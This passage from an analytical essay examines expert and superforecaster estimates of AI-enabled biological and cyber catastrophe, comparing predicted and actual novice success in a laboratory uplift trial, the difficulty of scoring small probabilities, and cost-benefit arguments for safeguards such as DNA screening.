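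The forecasters became a little less worried after a dull, reassuring result, which is roughly how they should have updated. Someone could repeat the exercise before and after the publication of a dramatic cyber case that contained no new information. If estimates jumped, that would be fairly direct evidence of bias.

### Do specialists overrate their own field?

Experts in the Delphi study rated severity only for risks in their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about what they study. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. However, weapons and cyberattacks also came first when everyone could choose their top concerns from all 24 risks, so specialists in that area can't fully explain its high ranking.

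Parry and colleagues could test biologists' judgement directly, because the Active Site trial produced an answer. These are the median predictions of how many novices would finish the core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts came in between. The virologists were furthest off, mostly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started, which would make them overestimate the number of potential attackers, but not necessarily the effect of AI.

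The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. In the other biological studies, specialists and general forecasters largely agreed. Williams and colleagues got similar results from both, as did Righetti's reviewers.

Some older evidence also suggests that specialists don't always rank biological risks highest. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, both experts and superforecasters thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, so it provides little evidence about the combination of AI and biology.

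### Can anyone score these forecasts?

A few years without an epidemic barely help to distinguish one small probability from another. If one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, it would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1.

Even forecasts over shorter periods can be hard to score. In a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007, but whether the experts were right to worry depends on whether they had that kind of attack in mind.

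Researchers can check forecasts of the steps leading to a catastrophe, and so far forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. AI matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than they expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory much less than they expected. These errors don't show whether the 0.3% estimate should be raised or lowered. The initial answers in Parry and colleagues' survey reflect this uncertainty. A quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

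Cyber forecasts are easier to score because the FBI publishes a total for reported losses every year. The panel's 2026 forecasts can be checked against it in 2027, but the total will not show how much of the loss AI caused.

### Acting on severity when the frequency is unknown

One reply to all these objections is that governments don't need a precise probability. They can ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a particular safeguard to be worth its cost.

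The experts thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the minimum in the question, the safeguards would save an expected 850 lives a year, worth about $7 billion at $8.3 million each. If the experts had overestimated the benefit tenfold, it would still be worth $700 million a year. A government could compare that figure with the cost of DNA screening and better protected models without settling whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%.

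Reversibility is also a reason to treat hacking and epidemics differently when their expected losses are equal. Companies can restore data, patch software and learn from one attack before the next. An epidemic can spread across the world before anyone understands it, and the deaths it causes are permanent. Waiting for evidence is therefore more reasonable for most hacking than for engineered pathogens, although an attack on a power grid could also be hard to reverse.

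This reasoning is dangerous because it can justify almost anything if the imagined death toll is large enough. Restricting biological data could delay treatments, which would also lead to deaths. The argument works best for measures that impose little burden and would still be worth having if the experts had overestimated the danger by a factor of ten. DNA screening may well be one of them, but closing off a whole field of research would need much better evidence.
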